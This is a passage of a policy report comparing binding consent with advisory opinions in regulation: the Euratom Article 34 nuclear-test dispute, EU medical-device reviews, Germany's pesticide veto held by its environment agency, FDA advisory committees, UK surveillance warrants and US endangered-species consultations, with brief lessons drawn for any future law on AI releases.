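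Article 34 does not specify who has to prove that an experiment is dangerous. Santer held that the Commission had to be convinced "scientifically and technically" of an infringement before it could act, according to reporting collected by European Sources Online, an archive on EU affairs. In effect, those who thought the tests were dangerous had to prove it, while France held most of the evidence. Paul Lannoye, a Belgian Green member of the Parliament, told European Voice, a Brussels newspaper, that the Karlsruhe institute seemed to have accepted what it was told "without much criticism".

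Three residents of Tahiti then asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the Commission's decision, in *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995). They argued that the Commission had either given its assent or wrongly refused to apply the article, and that its definition of danger left out indirect harm through the sea, air and soil. They cited an underwater landslide at Mururoa in 1979, after a device had jammed halfway down its shaft, and a Soviet test in 1987 that released radioactive gas, after which air and milk were found to be contaminated up to 2,000 km away.

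The Commission called this evidence tentative. It argued that it could neither give nor withhold assent because it had found that the article did not apply. Even if the article had applied, the Commission said, it would only have issued a non-binding opinion, because radiation was not liable to reach another member state. It added that suspending the decision could at most oblige it to reconsider the question, and could not give it a power to refuse.

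The court's president dismissed the application on 22 December 1995 without ruling on whether the tests were dangerous. The president found that the Commission's decision probably had legal effects, because it ruled out applying Article 34. But private individuals could challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerned them individually, and the tests threatened the three applicants in the same way as everyone else in the area. The president also left open whether the article covered military activities, which France denied.

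This was only an interim ruling, but it showed a weakness in the design. The Commission decided whether its own consent was necessary, and France had already tested twice before the Commission decided. Unlike Roquette in the isoglucose case, the people most at risk could not challenge the decision, because so many others shared the danger.

The two lost tests might have mattered less if Article 34 had barred a state from proceeding while the Commission decided whether the article applied.

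### Binding and non-binding opinions on medical devices

A manufacturer cannot sell a high-risk medical device in the EU until a notified body, an organisation designated to check products against EU rules, has certified it. The main procedure is in Annex IX of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Under the annex, the notified body must first consult another body about some devices, and only some of the resulting opinions are binding.

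Medical devices that contain a medicine in a supporting role need a binding opinion on that medicine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) web page *Medical devices with an ancillary medicinal substance* lists examples including drug-releasing stents, bone cement containing an antibiotic, and heparin-coated catheters. The notified body first verifies that the medicine is useful as part of the device. It then asks a national medicines authority or the EMA for an opinion on the medicine's quality and safety, including the benefits and risks of putting it in the device. If the substance comes from human blood or plasma, the notified body must ask the EMA.

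The authority has 210 days from receiving all the documents to give its opinion. The notified body must give the opinion due consideration and "shall not deliver the certificate if the scientific opinion is unfavourable." The authority is thus the consenting body, and the notified body is the deciding party, although the manufacturer still chooses whether to sell the device. If the manufacturer later wants to change the medicine or how it is made, the notified body must consult the authority again. The authority has 60 days to respond, and an unfavourable opinion again blocks approval of the change. The same binding rule covers devices containing non-living human tissue or cells, with 120 days for the first opinion.

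These reviews can take all the time allowed. EMA's list of past reviews, *CHMP opinions on consultation procedures on ancillary substances*, records 210 days of active review for one fertility-clinic product containing human albumin in 2017 and for another in 2023. Similar products took 174 days in 2006 and 176 in 2008.

The veto covers only the medicine. Under the annex, an expert panel supervised by the Commission advises on the clinical evidence for the device as a whole, but only for implants in the highest risk class and certain devices that deliver or remove medicines.

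The notified body writes a report on the manufacturer's clinical evidence and sends it to the Commission, which passes it to the panel. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion. It considers how new the device is, how much harm it could do, and whether similar devices have shown a worsening balance of benefit and risk or a significant rise in serious incidents. If it declines, it must give reasons, and the notified body may go ahead. If it takes the case, it has 60 days from receiving the documents to give its opinion. If it misses that deadline, the notified body may also go ahead.

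A critical opinion from the panel does not stop certification. If the panel finds the clinical evidence insufficient, or has serious concerns about the balance of benefit and risk, the notified body must "if necessary" advise the manufacturer to accept restrictions, such as limiting the device to certain patients, shortening the certificate's validity or running further studies after launch. A notified body that does not follow the panel's advice must fully justify its decision, and the Commission publishes both the opinion and the justification in the EU's device database.

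A new drug-releasing stent can fall under both procedures. A medicines authority can block the certificate if it finds the drug coating unsafe, but a panel cannot block it for lack of evidence that the stent helps patients. Patients are therefore better protected against an unsafe coating than against other harms from the stent. Risk alone does not easily explain why only some opinions are binding. The notified body must also consult a medicines authority about devices made of substances that must be absorbed throughout the body to work, but it need only give that opinion due consideration.

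The European Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is meant to simplify the device regulation and would amend the rules on the EMA's support for the expert panels.

### Triggers, proof and conditions

| | What triggers the requirement | Who has to prove the case | Can the body set conditions? | What the body cannot order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
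| ONR, British reactors | ONR specifies which steps need consent | The operator, through a safety case | Yes, including limits on running time | That a reactor run |
| Commission, Article 34 assent | Danger that could reach another member state | Not stated; in 1995, in effect those alleging danger | Not stated | That an experiment take place |
| Medicines authority, drug in a device | The device contains a medicine in a supporting role | The manufacturer supplies the evidence | Not stated; an unfavourable opinion blocks | That the notified body certify the device |
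| Expert panel, high-risk device | The type of device, then the panel's choice to take the case | The manufacturer supplies the evidence | It can only recommend them | That the notified body refuse or restrict a certificate |

The trigger in Article 34 depends on a judgement about danger, which is the question the review exists to answer, so a dispute over the trigger can use up the time for the review. It is much easier to settle whether a stent contains a drug, and the manufacturer knows the answer long before it applies. But a factual trigger like this can miss dangers its drafters did not foresee. ONR avoids both problems by holding a general power over the whole site and choosing when to use it, but this works only because every reactor operator already needs a licence. A law on AI releases could be triggered by a measurable fact, such as the computing power used in training, or by a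 finding that a model is dangerous. If the trigger were a finding, the law would need to specify what a developer may do while the consenting body decides.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Reactor 3 had to stay shut until EDF had justified running it, but France was free to test in the South Pacific despite the uncertainty. The Commission's inspectors could not enter some of the French facilities, and this did not count as a reason to stop the tests. Under a rule like ONR's, an operator that kept inspectors out would delay its own permission.

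The laws also differ in what the body can do after it has consented. ONR can withdraw its consent or order a reactor to shut down. The medicines authority can block a device before certification, but under Annex IX it can only advise afterwards. If it learns something new about the risk of a medicine in a certified device, it must advise the notified body on whether the balance of benefit and risk has changed. The notified body must take that advice into account when it reconsiders its assessment, but the annex does not require it to follow the advice.

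## What does German pesticide law show about a veto beside advice?

Before Germany's Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety (BVL) authorises a pesticide, section 34 of the Plant Protection Act requires it to consult two expert institutes and to obtain the agreement of a third body, which gives that body a veto. Because all of them assess the same product, the law allows an unusually direct comparison between a veto and advice.

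The two institutes are the Julius Kühn Institute (JKI), which does research on crops, and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which assesses risks to human health. BVL must hear both but may depart from their advice. The third body is the environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (UBA), which only advises on flight paths. Here, BVL needs UBA's agreement on whether the product or its waste would damage the natural environment. BVL therefore cannot authorise a herbicide if UBA refuses its agreement because of the risk to groundwater, but it may disagree with BfR about a risk to farm workers. In both cases BVL must still apply the safety criteria in EU law.

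UBA can also attach conditions, as the American research boards can. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Pesticide approval procedure greatly endangers protection of biodiversity* (2019), if a product's use in Germany would put the environment at risk, the agency agrees only if BVL imposes protective measures. If no measure would be enough, UBA withholds its agreement and the product stays off the German market.

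### The biodiversity conditions

A herbicide that clears a field of weeds also removes the plants that insects live on, which leaves birds with fewer insects to eat. From November 2018 UBA used its veto to make farmers compensate for this. The main account is Bundesregierung's *Fachliche und juristische Bewertung der geforderten Anwendungsbestimmungen des Umweltbundesamtes* (2019), the federal government's reply to questions from the liberal opposition party FDP. By 17 May 2019 UBA had attached biodiversity conditions to its agreement for 49 products, of which 42 were herbicides, four insecticides and three fungicides. Only seven of them contained glyphosate, the best-known weedkiller, although public argument centred on it. BVL expected the conditions to affect nearly all arable and vegetable crops.

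Under the conditions, a farmer could use the product only if the farm had enough "biodiversity areas". UBA weighted each area, and the weighted total had to equal at least 10% of the farm's arable land, so a farm with 200 hectares of arable land needed a weighted total of 20 hectares. UBA said experts recommended this share as the minimum refuge for insects, birds and mammals. The requirement was based on all of the farm's arable land, even if the farmer sprayed only one field. The FDP asked whether this was unfair to farms that used little of a product, and the government replied that it had no findings on the question.

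UBA judged products using manufacturers' studies, which followed standard test methods. If the intended dose killed or seriously damaged more than half of the test organisms, UBA concluded that the product would harm wild populations in fields and the food webs that depend on them. The government said it had no scientific findings on how much pesticides contribute to the decline in biodiversity, though it cited two research reports in support of UBA's approach. UBA had evidence that individual products were toxic, but much less evidence of how much its remedy would help wildlife.

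BVL thought that the law did not allow it to impose such measures when authorising a product. UBA's conditions were due to start on 1 January 2020, so in February 2019 BVL authorised 18 products without the conditions, but only until the end of 2019.

Applicants filed 22 administrative objections and six lawsuits against temporary authorisations of this kind, and an environmental organisation sued BVL for authorising a product without the conditions. In June 2019 senior officials of the agriculture and environment ministries were still negotiating. The government said it knew of no court ruling on whether BVL could disregard UBA's position if that position was unlawful.

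The episode is fairly good evidence that the veto changed BVL's behaviour. If BVL had needed only to consult UBA, it could have noted the proposed conditions, explained why it thought them unlawful and issued ordinary authorisations. Instead it had to find a temporary way around them. The episode also shows a gap in the Act, which required the two agencies to agree but gave them no quick way to settle a dispute about the law.

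### What the Braunschweig court decided

The administrative court in Braunschweig, which hears disputes over BVL's authorisations, held in judgments of 4 September 2019 that BVL must follow UBA's assessment but is not bound by those of JKI and BfR. This confirmed UBA's veto over BVL. However, the court's rulings that year on three products, none containing glyphosate, sharply limited the grounds on which UBA could use the veto.

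Two of the products were Corida, a herbicide, and Fasthrin 10 EC, an insecticide. UBA had agreed to them on condition that farms kept biodiversity areas. The court did not dispute that the products had the effects UBA described. It held that the authorisation procedure could consider only habitats and species for which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, had developed assessment methods. EFSA had no such method for wider effects on biodiversity, so UBA's condition had no legal basis.

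The third was Sunfire, a herbicide that breaks down into trifluoroacetate (TFA), which waterworks find hard to remove from groundwater. UBA had agreed to it on condition that farmers used it only once every three years on any field. In an interim ruling, the court found this condition unlawful too. UBA had relied on newer information about TFA, and the court held that the authorities could consider such information only in a future review, which would start with the Netherlands, the member state responsible for reporting on the substance.

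The veto therefore binds BVL, but a court can still review UBA's reasons. A manufacturer that objects to a condition can sue BVL, and if it wins, UBA's refusal to agree without that condition no longer counts. BVL is the defendant even if it shares the manufacturer's view of the law. After the 2019 rulings, UBA had to ask BVL to appeal by 28 October so that a higher court could settle the legal questions. A consenting body that cannot defend its own refusals in court depends on the deciding body to do so.

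The rulings also made the reach of the veto depend on how quickly EFSA writes its guidance. *Zulassungsverfahren für Pflanzenschutzmittel* (Wogram, 2025), a talk that a UBA pesticides official gave to Bavarian farmers, reported that the guidance on bees had grown from 3 pages to 266, and the guidance on birds and mammals from 74 to 358. Yet guidance was still missing or inadequate for amphibians, for insects that visit flowers, for animals and plants living in fields, and for dust from treated seed. Such dust killed bees in the Upper Rhine region in 2008, and UBA warned after the rulings that the authorities would have to ignore the danger until EFSA produced a method. A law on AI releases that allowed refusal only on the basis of officially approved evaluations would have the same weakness, because the body could not act on a danger that had no approved test.

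Five years after the rulings, the environmental foundation Aurelia (2024) challenged the EU's handling of glyphosate before the EU's General Court. It listed the Braunschweig case law among the legal obstacles that stop Germany from acting on a pesticide's indirect effects.

### Delays and lawsuits

German authorities used to miss the EU's deadlines for deciding on pesticides routinely. According to the FDP's 2019 questions, which cited an earlier government answer, BVL had not decided a single application within the EU time limits up to November 2018. The FDP blamed unclear responsibilities and agencies that often failed to agree, and the veto was an obvious possible cause.

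More recent figures weaken that explanation. In 2025 the agriculture ministry set up a temporary project group at BVL to clear the backlog, and Bundesregierung (2026) reported in July that the group had succeeded. BVL now finishes mutual recognition cases, in which another EU country has already authorised the product, within the required 120 days. In Wogram's figures, only three applications were overdue at UBA on 17 November 2025, by 48 days in total. UBA kept its veto throughout, so the veto cannot by itself explain the earlier delays. However, the 48 days are UBA's count of its own share of the work on one date, and do not measure how much of the earlier backlog was its fault.

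The manufacturers accept that decisions have become faster, but their association, the Industrieverband Agrar, now argues mainly that the decisions are bad. Its January 2026 position paper, *Zulassung reformieren, Lösungen im Pflanzenschutz ermöglichen*, counts about 350 legal disputes involving BVL, nearly 100 of them in court. The association says the veto often leads to contested restrictions or to refusals of products that neighbouring countries allow. Its later press release, *Pflanzenschutz-Zulassung*, adds that applicants have won many of the disputes.

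The 2019 rulings support part of this, since they found UBA's conditions unlawful. But the association does not break down the 350 disputes by cause. Applicants also have to take legal action when an authority misses a deadline, and winning such a case shows only that the authority was late. Opponents of an authorisation bring disputes too. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Pestizidklagen der Deutschen Umwelthilfe e.V* (2026), a list of the environmental group's legal challenges, includes an August 2023 objection to the glyphosate product Barclay Gallup Hi-Aktiv. The group wants BVL to withdraw the authorisation or at least add environmental conditions.

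The association also doesn't say how many products BVL refused because UBA withheld its agreement. The Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, gives no figure in its May 2026 resolution against the veto, and neither does the ministry in its reply. The 49 conditional agreements are a better guide to how UBA has used its power.

### Other reasons why products are missing

Some German farmers lack pesticides they need, and this is the political case against the veto, but much of the cause lies outside section 34. The EU decides which active substances manufacturers may use. Some important ones have lost their approval because they failed fixed safety criteria in the EU regulation, and ending UBA's veto would not bring them back. Bundesrat (2026) itself begins its resolution by blaming the gaps in crop protection on the loss of approved substances and the lack of new ones.

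The EU also divides the work by zones. One member state assesses a product for its zone, and the others are expected to rely largely on that assessment when deciding whether to authorise it themselves. UBA complains, as Wogram put it, that standards differ between countries and that the manufacturer chooses which one does the assessment. Germany then usually has no part in the peer review. To the industry, Germany appears to be refusing to accept what its neighbours have already checked. Both descriptions may be accurate, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the veto. A German condition adds cost for little benefit if the first assessment was careful, but if the manufacturer picked a lenient assessor, UBA may be the last body able to catch the mistake.

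The severity of the shortage depends on the measure. The Bundesrat relies on a national target that farmers should have at least three groups of active substances for 80% of relevant uses, to prevent pests from becoming resistant. It says practice is far from reaching that target. Six months before the Bundesrat's resolution, Wogram had told the Bavarian farmers that Germany had no fewer authorisations than other countries and no overall loss of active substances, while conceding that supply was precarious for certain crops. Umweltbundesamt's *Zonales Zulassungsverfahren für Pflanzenschutzmittel* reports a total of 1,047 products containing 278 active substances for 2023.

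Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Agrarministerkonferenz*, a press release from September 2026, cites BVL figures showing that in 2025 manufacturers sold more pesticide in Germany, measured by active substance, than in any year for over three decades, and that herbicide sales rose by about 26% in a year. These figures show that the veto has not kept total use down. The complaint about shortages may still be valid, because a grower of a minor crop can lack a suitable product while cereal farmers spray more than ever. The veto may also still be useful, since UBA's conditions govern which products farmers may use and where and how they may use them, which sales totals do not measure.

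Article 53 of the EU pesticide regulation offers a way around ordinary authorisation by allowing emergency authorisations for a limited time. The Bundesrat says that growers of many specialised crops can continue only because BVL issues these every year. Section 34's requirement of agreement applies to ordinary authorisations under Article 29, so the veto protects less than it seems to if exceptions become routine. Emergency authorisations can still be challenged in court. Tapp (2026), in *Gerichtsurteil*, reported on 2 December that Umweltinstitut München, a campaign group, had won a case against BVL and the manufacturer BASF, stopping further use of the herbicide Luxinum under an emergency authorisation.

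### The attempt to end the veto in 2026

The proposal would change one word in section 34(1), number 3, from *Einvernehmen* (agreement) to *Benehmen* (consultation), which would give UBA the same status as JKI and BfR.

The manufacturers mainly argue that responsibility for weighing health, effectiveness and the environment together should lie with the authorising office, and that an assessment agency should not be able to block the result. They add that BVL must already take environmental assessments into account, that neither EU law nor any other EU country provides for such a veto, and that the environment does not matter more than human health, on which BfR can only advise.

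The comparison with health is a fair criticism of the present law, but Parliament could also remove the inconsistency by giving BfR a veto. The argument that BVL already considers the environment is weaker. If BVL always reached UBA's conclusion, ending the veto would change nothing, so the manufacturers must expect it to decide differently in some cases. In the 2019 dispute, for example, BVL thought the biodiversity conditions were unlawful, and under a consultation rule it could have left them out of all 49 authorisations.

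Water managers want to keep the veto for the same reason. The Deutscher Bund der verbandlichen Wasserwirtschaft (DBVW), a federation of water management associations, wrote to the agriculture ministry on 13 April. DBVW's *Stellungnahme zur geplanten Abschaffung der Einvernehmensregel des Umweltbundesamtes* (2026) argues that the rule makes water protection a binding part of the decision, and that without it water would be one interest weighed against others. In the Sunfire case, farmers benefit from the herbicide while water utilities have to deal with the TFA.

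The two sides therefore disagree about whether harm to the environment should set a limit or be weighed against other effects. A veto suits the first view, because UBA does not have to consider farmers' losses. Under the second view, only an office that considers all the harms and benefits can decide sensibly. The EU regulation partly supports the first view, since it forbids authorising products with unacceptable effects on the environment, but somebody still has to judge what is unacceptable.

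In January the manufacturers also asked for a change to the silence rule, so that a product would count as authorised if the authority missed the legal deadline. This would be a separate and in some ways larger change, because a product could reach farms before any agency had finished assessing it, which consultation alone does not allow. Industrieverband Agrar's *Unsere Landwirtschaft braucht ein praxistaugliches Zulassungssystem für Pflanzenschutzmittel* repeats the demand and presents it as a way to give applicants certainty. The Bundesrat did not include it in its May resolution.

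UBA's suggestions would leave the veto in place. Wogram proposed faster EU guidance, a ruling from the European Court of Justice on the open legal questions, a conciliation procedure, and a system that assigns applications to member states so that manufacturers cannot choose their assessor. Conciliation would address the problem that arose in 2019, when neither BVL nor UBA could settle their dispute and companies went to court.

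The Bundesrat, which represents the states, adopted its resolution on 8 May 2026 on a proposal from Saxony. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) records that its agriculture and EU committees recommended the text, while its environment committee made no recommendation. Michael Wagner, president of the manufacturers' association, told the press that "the UBA veto must go" (Industrieverband Agrar, *Bundesrat fordert Korrekturen bei Pflanzenschutz-Zulassung*). On 24 July the agriculture ministry replied that it knew of the criticism but did not currently plan to change UBA's status.

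Saxony then drafted a bill. On 20 November the Bundesrat voted to introduce it in the Bundestag, the lower house, so members will have to deal with the question even though the ministry had no plans to raise it. Unless the Bundestag passes the bill, BVL will still need UBA's agreement.

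## How often is consent refused, and how often is advice ignored?

The German dispute produced no count of the products that UBA's veto had kept off the market, but better figures exist for three other arrangements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ignore its drug advisers, and in the main studies it went against between one in eight and about one in five of their votes. British judges must approve surveillance warrants, and in 2024 they refused about one application in 550. American wildlife officials can issue nearly binding findings, and over seven years they stopped no projects. These rates are hard to compare because the FDA chooses which drugs its advisers see, while the judges see every warrant.

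### The FDA and its advisory committees

The FDA can ask an advisory committee for its view before deciding on a product. The members are mostly outside doctors and scientists, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They usually vote in public, and the vote does not bind the agency.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings that included votes, held from 2008 to 2015, on drugs, devices and other medical products. They compared the agency's action with the majority vote on one question from each meeting and found that the two differed in 22% of cases. According to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 of those cases and more lenient in 21.

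A committee veto would have barred few of these departures. The FDA could still have turned down products its advisers liked. In twelve of the 21 lenient decisions, the FDA did not adopt within a year a warning, restriction or withdrawal that a committee wanted, and a body that can only block could not have ordered these measures. The veto would have applied only to the other nine decisions, which were approvals over eight years, eight of new products and one of a new use for an existing product.

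*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with its decisions (88%). For a veto, the votes against approval matter most. Committees voted against 66 new drugs, and the FDA approved 8 of them (12%) within a year. By 30 November 2022, it had approved 20 of 60 (a third), excluding drugs on which a committee had voted again.

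| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Share of disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 73% | 20% |

The table shows why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the FDA tends to be more cautious than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues concluded that it tends to be more lenient. After one year, the figures of Daval and colleagues look much like those in Zhang and colleagues' earlier study. Over a longer period, companies submit more data, and the FDA approves many of the drugs it first turned down, along with a good number that its committees had opposed.

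Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so the FDA often had evidence that the committee had never seen. The researchers found only eight drugs on which a committee voted a second time. In six of those cases the vote changed from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. On this record, a binding negative vote would often have led to a second meeting rather than a permanent ban.

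FDA advisory committees voted to delay approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both before then. The selinexor vote was 8 to 5, and one critic of the drug's approval pointed to fatal side effects in 8.9% of the patients in the trial.

Agreement between the FDA and a committee doesn't prove that the committee influenced the decision. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on panels that the agency has arranged to favour the answer it wants. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the third explanation in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. In 88 drug meetings, half of the voters were temporary members who joined for a particular meeting because of their expertise. The FDA's actions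 matched the temporary members' majority 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7%. That gap is small enough to be chance, so the study gives little support to that explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

The FDA also controls which questions reach a committee. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. At a conference session reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, Daval said that about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the FDA and its committees agreed 94% of the time in 2021 and 100% in 2022. Agreement may be this high partly because the agency did not ask when it expected a committee to disagree. For example, its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third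 dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised that dose without reconvening the committee.

Agencies may also skip consultation because meetings are expensive and take a lot of preparation. But an agreement rate can't show whether an agency listens to its advisers or consults them only on easy questions. Binding consent would largely remove this problem, because the agency could not skip the vote.

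### Aducanumab

The best-known departure from committee advice concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data seemed to show a benefit in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

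The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through its accelerated route, reasoning that the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that reasoning. Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-authored the study by Daval and colleagues, and Daval has said the controversy prompted the research. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug.

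The approval damaged the FDA's credibility, which is the main penalty for ignoring advice, but the drug still reached the market. If the committee's vote had been binding, the FDA would have had to come back with its new reasoning, much as the EU's Council had to consult the Parliament again after rewriting a regulation. The committee might have refused again, or it might have accepted the plaque evidence as enough for a provisional approval.

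It was also unusual. Daval estimated that there was about one approval a year over a committee's objection from 2010 to 2021, and few of those votes were as lopsided.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since disagreed with its advisers more often and consulted them less often. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven advisory meetings on drugs in 2025, and the agency went against three of the votes, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* lists the three cases. The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and it rejected a Seikagaku product after a positive one. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend, and a veto for the advisers would have changed only the two approvals.

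In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work. He later seemed to soften this, and he resigned in November. No committee met on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* describes what happened when the meetings resumed.

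AstraZeneca had tested its breast cancer drug camizestrant by switching patients to it as soon as a blood test found a mutation that makes tumours resistant to standard treatment. Doctors normally switch treatment only when the cancer has progressed. The panel voted 6 to 3 that the trial had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit. Panellists raised the lack of a survival benefit several times, although the trial was not designed to detect one.

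According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*, the agency then asked the company for more analyses and postponed its decision. The agency approved the drug on 4 September. In announcing the approval, FDA (2026) shared the panel's main doubt, acknowledging that nobody had yet confirmed that switching this early brings a clinically meaningful benefit, and it required further studies.

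It is hard to say whether a veto would have been better for these patients. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* reports a 56% lower risk of death or disease progression among patients who switched, but the survival data are still immature. If the drug proves to extend survival, a binding vote would have delayed a useful treatment; otherwise, it would have spared patients one that did not help them live longer.

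Other decisions followed the advice. In July 2025 advisers voted 10 to 1 that the makers of the antipsychotic Rexulti had not shown that it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA rejected the application. In July 2026 a panel voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, and the FDA rejected it for the second time in November. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* adds that before the first rejection, in 2025, a senior official had reportedly cancelled a committee meeting that a colleague had scheduled.

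Advisers can also be more lenient than the agency. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that in the same month as the deramiocel vote, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little solid evidence that they were safe or worked. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before a peptide meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the agency acts on such a vote, it will count as agreement in the statistics.

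### Surveillance warrants in Britain

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is a clear example of binding consent inside government. It requires two approvals for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, an arrangement known as the double lock. A minister, or for some police warrants a chief officer, first decides that the warrant is justified. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* explains that they cannot issue it until a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, also approves it. A minister whose warrant is refused can refer it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system. Urgent warrants can take effect before a judicial commissioner has seen them.

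In 2024, commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 applications in the categories where they can refuse, according to the commissioner's office, IPCO (*Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025).

| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception (reading or listening to communications) | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking devices) | 3,036 | 8 |
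| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Bulk personal datasets, class warrants | 90 | 1 |

Only ministers issue interception warrants, so the first row is a good measure of how often judges overruled ministers, which happened once. The hacking warrant figures include decisions by both ministers and police chiefs. Refusals also appear to have been rare in earlier years. IPCO called the small number in 2023 consistent with previous years, and from 2020 to 2024 commissioners refused none of 482 requests to renew long-running undercover police operations.

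Refusals were much rarer than requests for more information. In 93 cases in 2024, a commissioner asked the applicant for clarification. Most of these ended in approval after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. Under guidance published by Rotherham Council, authorities should leave out drafts when they count applications for the statistical returns. A draft that officials abandoned after an informal conversation would therefore not appear in the figures.

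IPCO also runs a much larger system for communications data, which covers who contacted whom, when and by what means, but not what they said. Its own staff decide on most applications for this data from the police and other bodies, and can authorise them, reject them or return them for rework.

| Year | Applications | Returned for rework | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 226,383 | 23,596 | 244 | 3,051 |
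| 2021 | 245,272 | 20,244 | 282 | 2,736 |
| 2022 | 270,842 | 21,529 | 100 | 4,087 |
| 2023 | 301,957 | 22,688 | 117 | 6,053 |
| 2024 | 329,098 | 29,129 | 65 | 8,558 |

The office rejected about one application in 5,000 in 2024, but about one in nine was returned, withdrawn or rejected. Over the four years to 2024, rejections fell by almost three quarters and withdrawals nearly tripled, while applications rose by 45%.

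In 2024, about 30% of the recorded reasons for returning applications concerned necessity and proportionality, the central legal tests. Another 10% were wrong dates or times, and many of the rest were also technical. So part of the reviewers' work was clerical, but a good part concerned whether the police should have the data at all. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, since an officer may drop a request because it looks weak or because the case has been solved.

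### Endangered species consultations

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that they fund, permit or carry out. The officials, usually from the Fish and Wildlife Service, consider whether a project would jeopardise a protected species or damage its critical habitat. In practice their power is much closer to consent than to advice, although their finding is not formally a veto. The Act forbids agencies to jeopardise protected species, so an agency that ignores a finding of jeopardy is likely to lose in court unless a special committee exempts the project.

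Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, analysed all 88,290 consultations that the US Fish and Wildlife Service recorded under the Endangered Species Act from January 2008 to April 2015. None of them stopped a project or led to extensive changes, as Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not* (2015) reported. Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, and wanted to rebut claims that the Act holds up development.

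Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles* reports 81,461 routine, informal consultations, which end when officials agree that a project is unlikely to harm a species, and 6,829 formal ones. The median informal consultation took 13 days, and the median formal one took 62. In two consultations, about one in 3,400 of the formal ones, officials found that the project was likely to jeopardize a species, and neither project was stopped.

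In testimony published by House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, Li told Congress that the Service had worked with other agencies to reduce harm and avoid a finding of jeopardy. By Li's account, officials obtained changes early and did not need to refuse. But "no project stopped" refers only to the effects of the Service's findings, so the count would probably leave out a developer who dropped a plan on learning that it crossed critical habitat.

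People with opposite complaints have cited the same result. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, objects that consultation adds costs and delay to every project it covers, even if it blocks none. Malcom and Li said their results raise the question of whether consultations protect species well enough. Both complaints could be right, because officials may impose paperwork on thousands of harmless projects while approving a few that do real damage.

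### What a low refusal rate can mean

A body may almost never refuse consent because it has taught applicants to fix or drop weak proposals before a decision, because it is bargaining for conditions, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, or because it approves everything, and the refusal rate looks the same in all three cases.

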